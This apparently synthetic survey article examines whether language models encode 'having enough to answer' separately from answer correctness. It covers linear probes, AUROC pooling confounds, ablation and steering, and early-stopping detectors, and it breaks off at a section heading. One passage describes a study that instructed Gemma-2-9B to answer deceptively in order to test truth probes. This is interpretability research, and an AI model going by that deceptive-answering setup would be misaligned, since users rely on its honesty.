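# Do Language Models Represent Having Enough to Answer Separately from Being Right?

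## What it means to have enough to answer, and how it is measured

Sufficiency means that a language model has the information it needs to answer a factual question, whether from training or from text supplied with the question, such as a retrieved article. Correctness means that the particular answer it gives is right. The two usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's internal state carries information about one, the other or both.

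In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model at Anthropic, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" They asked it once alone and once after a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, whose first sentence gives the founding date. If the model never learned the fact in training, four things can happen.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
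|---|---|---|
| **Enough** | It has the article and answers "Idaho" | It has the article and answers "Texas" |
| **Not enough** | It has no article and guesses "Idaho" | It has no article and guesses "Texas" |

The sufficiency and correctness labels agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so only cases in the other two cells can provide evidence that a sufficiency signal differs from a correctness signal.

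Those cells are not rare. Uyar, in *Binary Context Sufficiency in Hidden States*, counted 368 wrong answers from sufficient context and 87 right answers from insufficient context in one test run. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the supplied text was insufficient. Few of those correct answers need to have been lucky guesses. They list eight explanations, including yes/no questions with even odds, text that fills one gap in what the model already knows, and errors by the automated rater that labelled the texts. They think the most important explanation is that the model had learned the answer in training, so it had enough to answer even though the text was insufficient.

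To identify correct answers that are lucky, an experimenter needs facts that no model could have learned. In *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated logs of imaginary devices and cut them short. They told the model to write UNDETERMINED if the visible log left the answer open. On 203 inputs that did leave it open, Qwen3-32B gave the answer from the full log 87 times and wrote UNDETERMINED seven times. On the same inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the full-log answer 85 times and wrote UNDETERMINED 21 times. Ordinary grading would have marked all of these matches correct. Both models ran with reasoning switched off and a 64-token limit on replies, so the results may understate how often they can abstain.

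### Three meanings of "enough"

"Enough to answer" can describe a text, a question or a model, and experimenters have used it for all three.

Context sufficiency is a property of the text. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Xue and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a text is sufficient only if every complete history compatible with it gives the same answer. The Ali example fails this test, because Ali could live in Texas and be on holiday in France. Under their standard, the same text can also be sufficient for one question but not another. For example, if a log shows a device accepting a route to channel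 A and then breaks off, it settles which route came first but not which channel the device is on later, because a missing entry could have moved it to channel B.

Neither definition refers to a model or needs an answer key. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient even if it is false, so when a model faithfully repeats a mistaken article, its answer belongs in the "enough and wrong" cell. They found such cases, as well as cases where the model failed to combine facts that were all present.

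Answerability is a property of the question. "In which year did the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame move to Texas?" has no answer if the hall never moved, whatever text is retrieved. Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions like this out of their tests. Researchers also call a question "unanswerable" when a given passage lacks the answer, which is the same as context insufficiency. A signal trained on one kind of unanswerable question may not detect the other.

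Then there is the model's own chance of success. On this view a prompt is sufficient when this model, with this text and whatever it learned in training, would probably answer correctly, which is how Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define it. For deciding whether to answer or look for more information, this is the most useful of the three. It is also very close to correctness. Write Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. The chance of success on a prompt x is

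p(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | x) = E[Y | x],

which is simply correctness averaged over repeated attempts. The only thing left to separate the two is the luck of a single draw. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, even that goes: p(x) is 0 or 1, it equals Y, and the two odd cells in the table are empty by definition.

The choice of definition therefore partly determines the result before any measurement. Labeling prompts by the model's success rate makes sufficiency hard to separate from correctness, while labeling them by the contents of the text allows the two to differ.

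### P(IK) and P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues used two measures that later work still relies on. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when the experimenters show it its own answer to a question and ask whether that answer is true or false. P(IK), for "I know", is a forecast, made from the question alone, of whether the model will answer correctly.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trains a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The training data came from sampling 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and marking each one right or wrong. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared in the data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". A value head, which is a small extra output added to the model, was trained to predict these labels at the last token of the question.

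On the rodeo question, P(IK) was 18% without the article and 78% with it, although training had used only questions without accompanying text. P(IK) was trained to predict the fraction of right answers, so it estimates expected success. The article raises expected success, so the increase need not reflect a separate judgement about the text. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested an example of the problem this can cause. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and names numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four. Its P(IK) should be about 0.75, even though its answers use no knowledge of composite numbers.

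P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for models generally. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, then compared their scores on questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore carries some information specific to each model, but the gap is only about six points, so general difficulty could still account for much of the score.

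P(IK) therefore estimates how often a model would answer a question correctly over many attempts, while P(True) estimates whether one particular answer is correct. A model could have distinct signals for these two and still have no signal for whether the context contains enough information to answer.

### Reading a hidden state

Training P(IK) adjusted the whole model, so its success does not show what the model contained before training. Probing does not change the model. As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Pythia-160M, a very small model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state.

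A linear probe turns one hidden state h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. The experimenter fits the weights w and the offset b on labelled examples, then tests them on held-out examples. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this formula to multiple-choice questions to test whether a layer carries information about which option is correct.

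Another method takes less computation because it needs no fitting. It subtracts the mean hidden state of the insufficient prompts from that of the sufficient ones. This gives a difference-of-means direction d, and d·h scores a new prompt. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) builds a direction for correctness this way from only fifty labelled examples. The method's obvious weakness is that d also includes any other average difference between the two groups, such as length or tone.

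The usual measure of success is AUROC. Pick one positive and one negative example at random; AUROC is the chance that the positive one scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S₊ > S₋) + ½ Pr(S₊ = S₋).

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC while its probabilities are very inaccurate. P(IK) reached 0.864 on new trivia questions but, without further training, only 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

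A high score shows that the labels can be recovered from the hidden state, but not what property the probe is using to recover them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy. The three sets of problems also differed in format, and that difference entirely explained the separation.

### Detecting, steering and ablating

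A probe can detect the right property even if the model doesn't use that property. To test whether the model uses it, experimenters change the hidden state while the model runs.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to a model's hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αd. If adding a "not enough" direction makes the model say "I don't know" more often, then moving the hidden state in that direction can cause abstention. But the change may be far larger than any that occurs in ordinary use, so steering does not show that the model normally relies on the direction.

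Ablation tests whether a model relies on a direction by removing it from the activation h, which gives h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is the direction scaled to length one. If the model then abstains less, its abstention depended on something along that direction. When the behaviour did not change, many researchers have also concluded that the model did not need the information.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a hidden state stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number without loss. Behaviour collapses if later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second, but the information is still there in both cases. The same thing happened in a small network trained to track whether a string held an odd or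 even number of ones, where a refitted probe scored 0.988 after ablation, compared with 0.987 before.

Jiang addresses this by removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for the random directions. These were small models on artificial tasks, but the argument about (y, y) does not depend on model size. Ablating a single direction shows how well a model performs without that direction, but does not establish whether the model needs the information.

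### Encoded, used, reported

A signal is *encoded* if a probe can read it from the hidden state, *used* if it affects what the model does, and *reported* if the model can state it when asked.

Philosophers have argued for the first of these distinctions on general grounds. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) argues that a model represents a property only if an internal state carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the state can get the property wrong. The last condition matters here because a state that wrongly indicated "enough" would help explain a confident guess. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, although people don't use that information to navigate.

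Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that much of what a probe for truth read had little effect on the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively, and used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split its hidden states into 16,384 features. They then listed the features that the probe weighted most and the features to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. The lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting as many from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When they repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the gap shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%, but the order held every time.

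A model can also encode a signal that doesn't show in its output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in problems given to three small models. Probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994, while the best surface signal for each model reached only 0.574 to 0.622. But the same probes were at chance (0.49 to 0.53) in predicting whether the error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, so in this case detecting a problem with the input was almost unrelated to predicting a wrong answer.

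### Why one variable has to stay fixed

Usually they are related, and that creates a trap for anyone comparing sufficiency with correctness. Imagine 100 prompts, half of them sufficient.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Insufficient** | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A perfect sufficiency detector would score every sufficient prompt 1 and every insufficient prompt 0, and would have no other information. How well would its scores predict whether the model answers correctly?

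There are 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 2,500 pairs. In 40 × 40 = 1,600 of them the right answer came from a sufficient prompt and the wrong one from an insufficient prompt, and the detector ranks them properly. In 10 × 10 = 100 it is the other way round and the detector is wrong. The remaining 800 pairs come from the same group and tie. That gives

AUROC = (1,600 + ½ × 800) / 2,500 = 0.80.

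Among the sufficient prompts alone, this sufficiency detector gives every prompt a score of 1, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. The scores also tie among the insufficient prompts, with the same result. A paper could still mistakenly report the detector as a good correctness probe. Because the table is symmetrical, the reverse mistake is also possible. A perfect correctness detector would predict sufficiency with an AUROC of 0.80 while containing no other information about the text.

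Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula for pairs that come from the same group or from different groups:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that fall inside one group. Here λ is 0.32, the within-group figure is 0.5 and the between-group figure is about 0.94. Bulut's own groups are mathematics problems, each attempted several times. Reconstructing a published result, Bulut could predict success from the first four tokens of an attempt with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Among attempts at the same problem the figure was 0.496. The signal had been picking out easy problems. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled figure cannot reveal this at all.

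Two other papers also show that a pooled score can be high even when a measure ranks items poorly within a question or benchmark. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one measure of token-level certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 when answers to all questions were pooled, but 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question. About 99% of the pooled pairs came from different questions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that a predictor scored 0.806 by giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, although such a predictor cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

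An experiment can therefore show that a model encodes sufficiency apart from correctness only if it holds correctness fixed. Uyar, for instance, tests a sufficiency probe on right answers only and then on wrong answers only. Showing that the model encodes correctness apart from sufficiency requires looking within the sufficient prompts or within the insufficient ones. Both tests need some cases where the model has enough but answers wrongly, and some where it lacks enough but answers correctly. If "enough" just means that the model will succeed, and the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, no such cases exist and neither test can be run.

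## Changing the context while keeping the question fixed

Holding correctness fixed requires many questions whose texts have reliable sufficiency labels. Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater to produce these labels. People labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and text by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given written instructions, one worked example, and only the question and text from each pair, and its labels matched the human ones 93% of the time. A much cruder test, which checks whether the text contains the known right answer, matched them 81% of the time.

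A text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the usual causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but doesn't mention a laboratory.

The rater is less accurate when a question needs more steps. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) gave the rater's instructions to GPT-4o, which was right 84% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that typically need two paragraphs. It was right 65% and 59% of the time on two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts.

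### How often models answer without enough

Of the 115 hand-labelled pairs, 52 had insufficient text. Joren and colleagues recorded what five models did with them.

| Model | Wrong answers, of 52 | Abstentions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 (40%) | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 (37%) | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 27B | 18 (35%) | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 (19%) | 38 | 4 |
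| GPT-4o | 8 (15%) | 32 | 12 |

With only 52 pairs, one answer changes a percentage by about two points. On larger sets, which the rater labelled, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained.

Insufficient text may even lead to more wrong answers than no text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those whose retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

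These models date from 2024, but small open models still have the problem. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told twelve small open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents. Some also refused too often when the documents were sufficient, in the worst case 29.7% of the time.

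Joren and colleagues then combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, and used both to decide when the model should abstain. Compared with using the estimate alone, this raised accuracy by up to 10 points on the questions the model answered, though it gave Gemma no benefit on MuSiQue. So the label can add information that a model's confidence lacks. But the label came from a second model that had read the text separately, so this result doesn't show whether the answering model holds the same information.

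### Four contexts for each question

Uyar tested this on HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, where one paragraph identifies what to look up in another. Chen and colleagues give the example "When was Parasite's director born?" Answering it requires both a paragraph that names Bong Joon-ho as the director of *Parasite* and another that gives Bong's year of birth, 1969.

Each question appears with four different contexts, each made up of four paragraphs.

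| Context | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Both supporting paragraphs, plus easy distractors | Sufficient |
| Noisy | Both supporting paragraphs, plus harder distractors | Sufficient |
| Support missing | A distractor replaces one supporting paragraph | Insufficient |
| Misleading near-miss | A paragraph with similar wording replaces one supporting paragraph | Insufficient |

For the *Parasite* question, a near-miss might be a paragraph about the birth of a different Korean director. Every question appears twice with each label, so identifying the easy questions doesn't help a probe. A control given only the question scored exactly 0.500.

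The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first answered every question closed-book, and the main results use only the questions it got wrong. Without this screening, a model that could state when Bong was born without any context would have enough to answer in all four cases, regardless of the labels. This is a large problem for HotpotQA. When Jain and Garimella removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer unaided, only 2,291 of 7,405 remained.

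Screening doesn't remove all relevant knowledge, though. A model may fail the whole question because it can't name the director of *Parasite*, even if it can give Bong's birth year. With the paragraph naming Bong, it can supply the birth year from memory. Joren and colleagues also found right answers from insufficient text after removing the questions a model could answer closed-book. So for some of the right answers in Uyar's "insufficient" group, the model probably had enough between the text and its memory.

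Qwen received the question and the four paragraphs, then generated two short reasoning steps. Uyar took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the end of the first step and the end of the second. Uyar trained a linear probe to separate sufficient from insufficient contexts on 1,242 groups of four prompts, used another 376 groups to choose the layer, and held back 388 groups (1,552 prompts) for the test.

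The table gives the AUROC for separating sufficient from insufficient contexts, on questions Qwen could not answer closed-book.

| Score | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of prompt | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| Probe, end of step 2 | 0.952 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Word overlap | 0.815 | – | – |
| Correctness probe | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| Model's own sufficiency report | 0.735 | – | – |
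| Output confidence | 0.592 | – | – |

The last two columns hold correctness fixed, so a perfect correctness detector would score 0.5 in both. The sufficiency probe's score barely drops there, which is good evidence that the probe detects something other than whether the answer will be right.

The probe also does about as well at the end of the prompt as after two reasoning steps; the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.201). What it detects is therefore already present before the model starts writing.

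Output confidence, which comes from the probabilities of the answer tokens, scored only 0.592. Chen and colleagues found something similar with questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised. Four scores computed from a generated answer, including P(True), ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. Still, both experiments suggest that a model can be confident in an answer the text doesn't support.

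The probe (0.952) outperformed the model's own report (0.735), which may mean that the model encodes the signal but reports it poorly. The comparison favours the probe, though, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled contexts of exactly this kind, while the model had to judge them from an instruction. The model also answered with one of two labels, so many of its scores tied.

Chen and colleagues ran a closer comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on HotpotQA. They measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the sufficient context scores above the insufficient one for the same question. The model's explicit label scored 0.521. A shorter prompt, scored by the probability of "yes" against "no", scored 0.684, and a direction in the hidden state, fitted only on other datasets, scored 0.714. Across six datasets, the shorter prompt averaged 0.664 and the direction 0.744. The hidden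 state still did better than the model's report, but much of the gap in Uyar's table may come from the format of the report and the probe's training.

### What the correctness probe learned

In this test run, Uyar counted 368 wrong answers from sufficient contexts and 87 right answers from insufficient ones. Half of the 1,552 prompts had sufficient context, so each row below totals 776. The other two cells follow by subtraction, assuming every prompt received a graded answer.

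| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient** | 408 | 368 | 776 |
| **Insufficient** | 87 | 689 | 776 |

These totals cover the whole test run, before the closed-book screening. The AUROCs cover only the questions that passed the screening, and the paper does not report how many did. The AUROC of 0.979 for right answers was therefore computed from at most 87 insufficient contexts, and probably fewer.

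The table also gives a sense of how far correctness alone could take a probe. A perfect correctness detector would separate these sufficient and insufficient prompts with an AUROC of

(408 × 689 + ½ × 289,048) / 776² ≈ 0.71,

where 289,048 is the number of tied pairs. The figure for the screened questions would be somewhat different, but 0.952 is far above it.

Uyar trained the correctness probe on the same hidden states, labeled by whether the answer was right or wrong. If the probe had learned only correctness, it would have separated sufficient from insufficient contexts no better than chance (0.5) once correctness was fixed. It scored about 0.77, so it had partly learned sufficiency. This is easy to explain, because 408 of the 495 right answers in the table (82%) came from sufficient contexts.

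This doesn't weaken the result for the sufficiency probe, but it means the experiment supports only half of the distinction. The other half depends on how well the correctness probe ranks answers within the sufficient contexts or within the insufficient ones, which Uyar does not report. A later section covers work on reasoning models that tests correctness signals more directly.

### Could the probe be matching passages?

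Uyar made sure that the insufficient contexts never contained the right answer. That keeps the labels accurate, but it also means that every insufficient context lacks a particular passage. The probe might detect whether that passage is present, not whether the text answers the question. In the *Parasite* example, the two supporting paragraphs both mention Bong Joon-ho, so a probe could score well just by detecting that two paragraphs share an unusual name.

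Chen and colleagues show how strong such cues can be. They also took HotpotQA questions and replaced one supporting passage with a distractor. They then computed the share of the question's words that each passage contained, giving more weight to rare words, and used the lowest share in each set of passages as its score. The sufficient set scored higher 94.1% of the time. A classifier given the passages without the question reached 76.3%, even though judging whether a text answers a question requires knowing the question.

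Uyar chose the replacement passages differently, and word overlap scored only 0.815 there, so the same cues may be weaker in that data. But a different overlap measure might have scored closer to the probe, and a hidden state could easily contain the information that the passages-only classifier used.

Removing the page titles and rerunning the experiment lowered the probe's score slightly, to 0.936, and the word-overlap score to 0.762. The probe still scored 0.959 among right answers alone and 0.934 among wrong answers alone. Titles were therefore not the main cue. The probe could still be using the subject's name, though, since a Wikipedia paragraph usually gives it in the first sentence as well.

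A better test keeps the passage the same and changes the question. The dataset SQuAD 2.0 allows this because its annotators wrote unanswerable questions about passages that answer other questions. On this dataset, Chen and colleagues' word-coverage measure scored 0.577, a classifier that saw only the question scored 0.607, and their hidden-state direction, fitted without any SQuAD examples, scored 0.712. A missing passage can't explain that result, which suggests that hidden states carry information about whether a passage answers a question, although 0.712 is far below 0.952. The same direction scored only 0.583 on the invented news events, where the insufficient sets lacked a needed article.

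### Missing and misleading evidence

Uyar originally wanted to separate sufficient, missing and misleading contexts, but the probe could barely distinguish missing from misleading ones. Its AUROC for that distinction was 0.505 at the end of the second step (95% interval 0.477 to 0.532) and 0.576 at the end of the prompt. Uyar therefore merged the two into a single "insufficient" class after seeing the first results.

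The model may not represent the difference, or the misleading contexts may not have been very misleading. The near-misses were supposed to share more words with what they replaced, but word overlap also separated the two kinds of context poorly, at 0.580.

Some results suggest that models respond differently to missing evidence and misleading evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes an experiment by Setiawan on small models, including Llama 3.1 8B. An explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. A detector that only separates sufficient from insufficient evidence might catch both cases, but its output would not show whether a user should look for more text or distrust the text already there.

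### A second model

Uyar repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe scored 0.803, no better than the 0.806 from word overlap. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence when it is substantially above an appropriate baseline. By that standard, the DeepSeek result is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond word overlap.

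This run may not have been a fair trial, however. The model failed to follow the two-step format on any of the first seven groups sampled, so Uyar had to force it to begin its reasoning and treat the first two sentences as the two steps. Although half the contexts in the screened test set contained everything needed to answer, only three answers were right, too few to test the probe on right answers alone. The run mostly shows how much the main result depends on a single model and prompt.

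### A larger experiment with a similar design

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Knowing Before Answering*. They paired each of 2,391 questions from three datasets with three sets of five documents. One set contained the document with the answer, one lacked it, and one contained two versions of that document with conflicting answers. They replaced real names with invented ones so that models could not rely on memory.

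Their probe predicted which of the three labels applied from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Across 16 models, its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, compared with 0.33 for guessing. So in many models, the hidden state after reading the prompt contains considerable information about the state of the evidence. However, most of the models did little better than chance when prompted to refuse or point out a conflict themselves.

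The probe also identified conflicts well, recognising 94% of them in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whereas Uyar failed to separate missing from misleading contexts. But each conflicting set contained two nearly identical documents, a pattern that a probe could easily detect without comparing their answers.

The worry about matching passages applies here too, because the insufficient sets never contained the answer document. A word-frequency classifier scored only 0.356, but that does not settle the matter, because it learned which words went with which label and did not measure how well the documents covered the question. That coverage was the strong cue in Chen and colleagues' HotpotQA data.

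Huq and colleagues also applied the probe to RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples with only two labels. Accuracy was 0.84 to 0.92, but macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight even if one is rare, was only 0.63 to 0.65. A gap like this usually means that a classifier does well on the common label and poorly on the rare one.

Uyar did not test whether the model uses the signal. Huq and colleagues tried to, by inserting the hidden state from one prompt into the model while it processed another. When they moved a state from an insufficient prompt into a sufficient one, or the other way round, the output of a probe on later layers often changed to match the source prompt. This is weak evidence that the model uses the signal, because the result is still a probe's output. The models' wording also differed substantially from the original in 63–83% of cases. But a whole hidden state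 carries the names and facts in the source documents along with any sufficiency signal, so those could have caused the change in wording.

Huq and colleagues used steering as a more specific test. They added the average difference between insufficient and sufficient prompts to the model's internal values, and did the same for conflicting prompts. On 80 examples, this partly shifted some models towards the right kind of reply, but two models kept answering every question.

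None of these tests held correctness fixed. Huq and colleagues did not sort their prompts by whether the model answered correctly, so their probes may be detecting expected success as well as sufficiency. The evidence separating the two still comes from Uyar's run on one 7-billion-parameter model.

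## Detecting when a model has read or gathered enough

Uyar compared contexts of the same size for the same question. In practice the context often grows, as when a model reads a long document in order or an agent runs one search after another. A sufficiency signal could help decide when to stop. But a detector could then use the amount of text read as a shortcut, because a model that has read more is more likely to have read enough.

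### Stopping partway through a document

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, cut each document into ten equal chunks and gave the model the first 10%, the first 20%, and so on up to the whole text. They labelled each of these prefixes sufficient if it included the last passage needed to answer the question. If that passage is in the fourth chunk, only prefixes of 40% or more are sufficient.

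Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Xie and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each head's output and ranked the heads by how well their probes identified sufficient prefixes. The best heads were mostly in the middle layers. They trained eight small classifiers on the top five heads, kept the best four and averaged their scores. When the average reaches a threshold τ, the model stops reading and answers. With a higher τ, the model stops too early less often but reads more of the text.

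They measured detection with F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the sufficient prefixes that the detector finds, FN those it misses, and FP the insufficient prefixes it calls sufficient. The table gives F1 out of 100 across six question-answering datasets.

| Model | Probes on attention heads | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 88.3 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 8B | 89.8 | 69.7 |
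| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 91.1 | 83.1 |

The probes do about equally well at every model size, while the models' own yes-or-no reports are much better in larger models. This suggests that small models encode a signal they cannot report.

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 1B as a sufficiency classifier. It scored 79.5, while probes on the same model's attention heads scored 88.3. Fine-tuning can in principle use any information available to a probe, so the lower score probably reflects the training, which lasted one pass through the data.

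With the probes controlling when they stopped, the models read about 75% of the text in the shorter documents, and their average accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.2%. The paper's headline 3.4% improvement is this 1.3-point gain as a share of the original 37.9%. On documents of up to 40,000 tokens, the models read about 79% of the text, and accuracy rose from 30.3% to 30.8%. The paper gives no error bars, so gains this small may be noise. The method clearly reduces reading with little loss of accuracy.

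### What a detector could score from position alone

Xie and colleagues spread the needed passages evenly through the documents, so about half of the prefixes contain enough to answer. They argue that this prevents a bias towards early or late stopping. However, the fraction of the document read still predicts whether a prefix is sufficient. The needed passage has ended in about one document in ten after 10% of the text, and in about nine in ten after 90%.

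The calculation that follows is not in their paper. Let t be the fraction read and u the point where the needed passage ends, with u equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A prefix is sufficient if t ≥ u, so

Pr(sufficient | t) = t.

Now score every prefix by t and nothing else. If the prefixes are spread evenly too, the sufficient ones have density 2t, and the share of insufficient ones shorter than t is 2t − t². This gives

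AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2t(2t − t²) dt = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

For F1, the rule needs a cutoff c and calls every prefix with t ≥ c sufficient. Then

F1 = (1 − c²) / (1.5 − c),

which peaks at about 0.76 when c is 0.38. So a rule that has never seen the question or the document reaches an AUROC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76.

With exactly ten prefixes, as in the experiment, the best F1 is slightly higher, at 0.78. The next table compares this version of the rule with the probes on the smallest model. Its last column gives the share of sufficient prefixes that a detector finds when at least 90% of its "sufficient" labels are correct.

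| Detector | F1 | Sufficient prefixes found at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every prefix sufficient | 71 | – |
| Uses position only | 78 | 49% |
| Probes on LLaMA 3.2 1B | 88.3 | 85.9% |

The probes do much better than the position rule in the last column, so they very likely detect something about the content. But their F1 of 88.3 is less impressive than it looks, because the fair baseline is about 78. Asking the models whether they had enough worked less well. At 1 and 8 billion parameters, it scored below always answering "sufficient", and at 14 billion it only matched the position rule.

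A real probe may not be able to use position this well. The model's input shows how many tokens have been read but not how many remain, and the long documents varied widely in length (mean about 23,000 tokens, standard deviation about 7,000). But in some of the datasets the needed passages clustered towards the middle, which makes position more informative than the calculation assumes.

Neither the main text nor the appendices of *Knowing When to Stop* includes a control that could settle how much the probes rely on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies probes on chains of reasoning, describes a suitable one. It shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position and trains a second probe on the shuffled labels. The second probe can succeed only by learning how common each label is at each position,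 so the gap between the two probes' AUROCs measures what the original probe detects beyond these frequencies. For documents, this would mean shuffling labels among all the 10% prefixes, then among all the 20% prefixes, and so on.

Agents can take a similar shortcut by counting turns. *CaRT* (2025) trains models on pairs of nearly identical histories, one in which stopping is appropriate and one with a small change that makes it inappropriate. A rule based on the number of turns should fail on such pairs.

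The probes could also be matching passages to the question's subject, as Uyar's could. Xie and colleagues made each long document by joining several from the same dataset, so a probe that only detected the one on the right subject would often score well.

LLaMA 3.2 1B answered only 14.2% of questions correctly after reading the shorter documents in full, even though the full document is always sufficient. A detector that recognised only right answers would miss most of the sufficient prefixes, but the probes found 85.9% of them at 90% precision. The probes must therefore be detecting something other than whether the answer will be right. They could still be detecting expected success, which presumably rises once the model has read the needed passage, even if the model usually fails.

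### Stopping when the answer settles

A model can also use its own draft answers to decide when to stop reading, without a sufficiency detector. In *The Model Knows When to Stop* (Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues, 2026), models take notes on each chunk and draft an answer from the notes. The model stops reading once it gives its draft a probability of at least 0.995 and the draft has barely changed over the last three chunks. A draft such as "I do not know" cannot trigger a stop.

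They tested this on 250 documents in which a single planted sentence contains the answer, so they knew when each model had read enough. Across five models, the rule stopped before the planted sentence in 0% to 12% of cases. Asking the models to rate from 0 to 100 whether their notes were sufficient caused premature stops in 8.4% to 45.6% of cases.

In this task, the model's confidence in its answer is a good proxy for sufficiency, but in Uyar's experiment output confidence barely separated sufficient from insufficient contexts. The texts probably explain the difference. A planted fact is hard to guess, so the model has little reason to settle on an answer before reading it. Uyar's insufficient contexts contained related paragraphs that could support a confident wrong answer. Alyobi and colleagues acknowledge that the model can settle on a wrong answer.

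Larger models can also report fairly well whether they have enough to answer when the task is simple. Alyobi and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B after each chunk whether to stop or continue. On the planted-sentence task, this method used 36% fewer tokens, and the model still answered every question correctly. On LongBench-v2, a harder set of questions about long documents, it used 65% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 50.7%.

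### Predicting success from partial evidence
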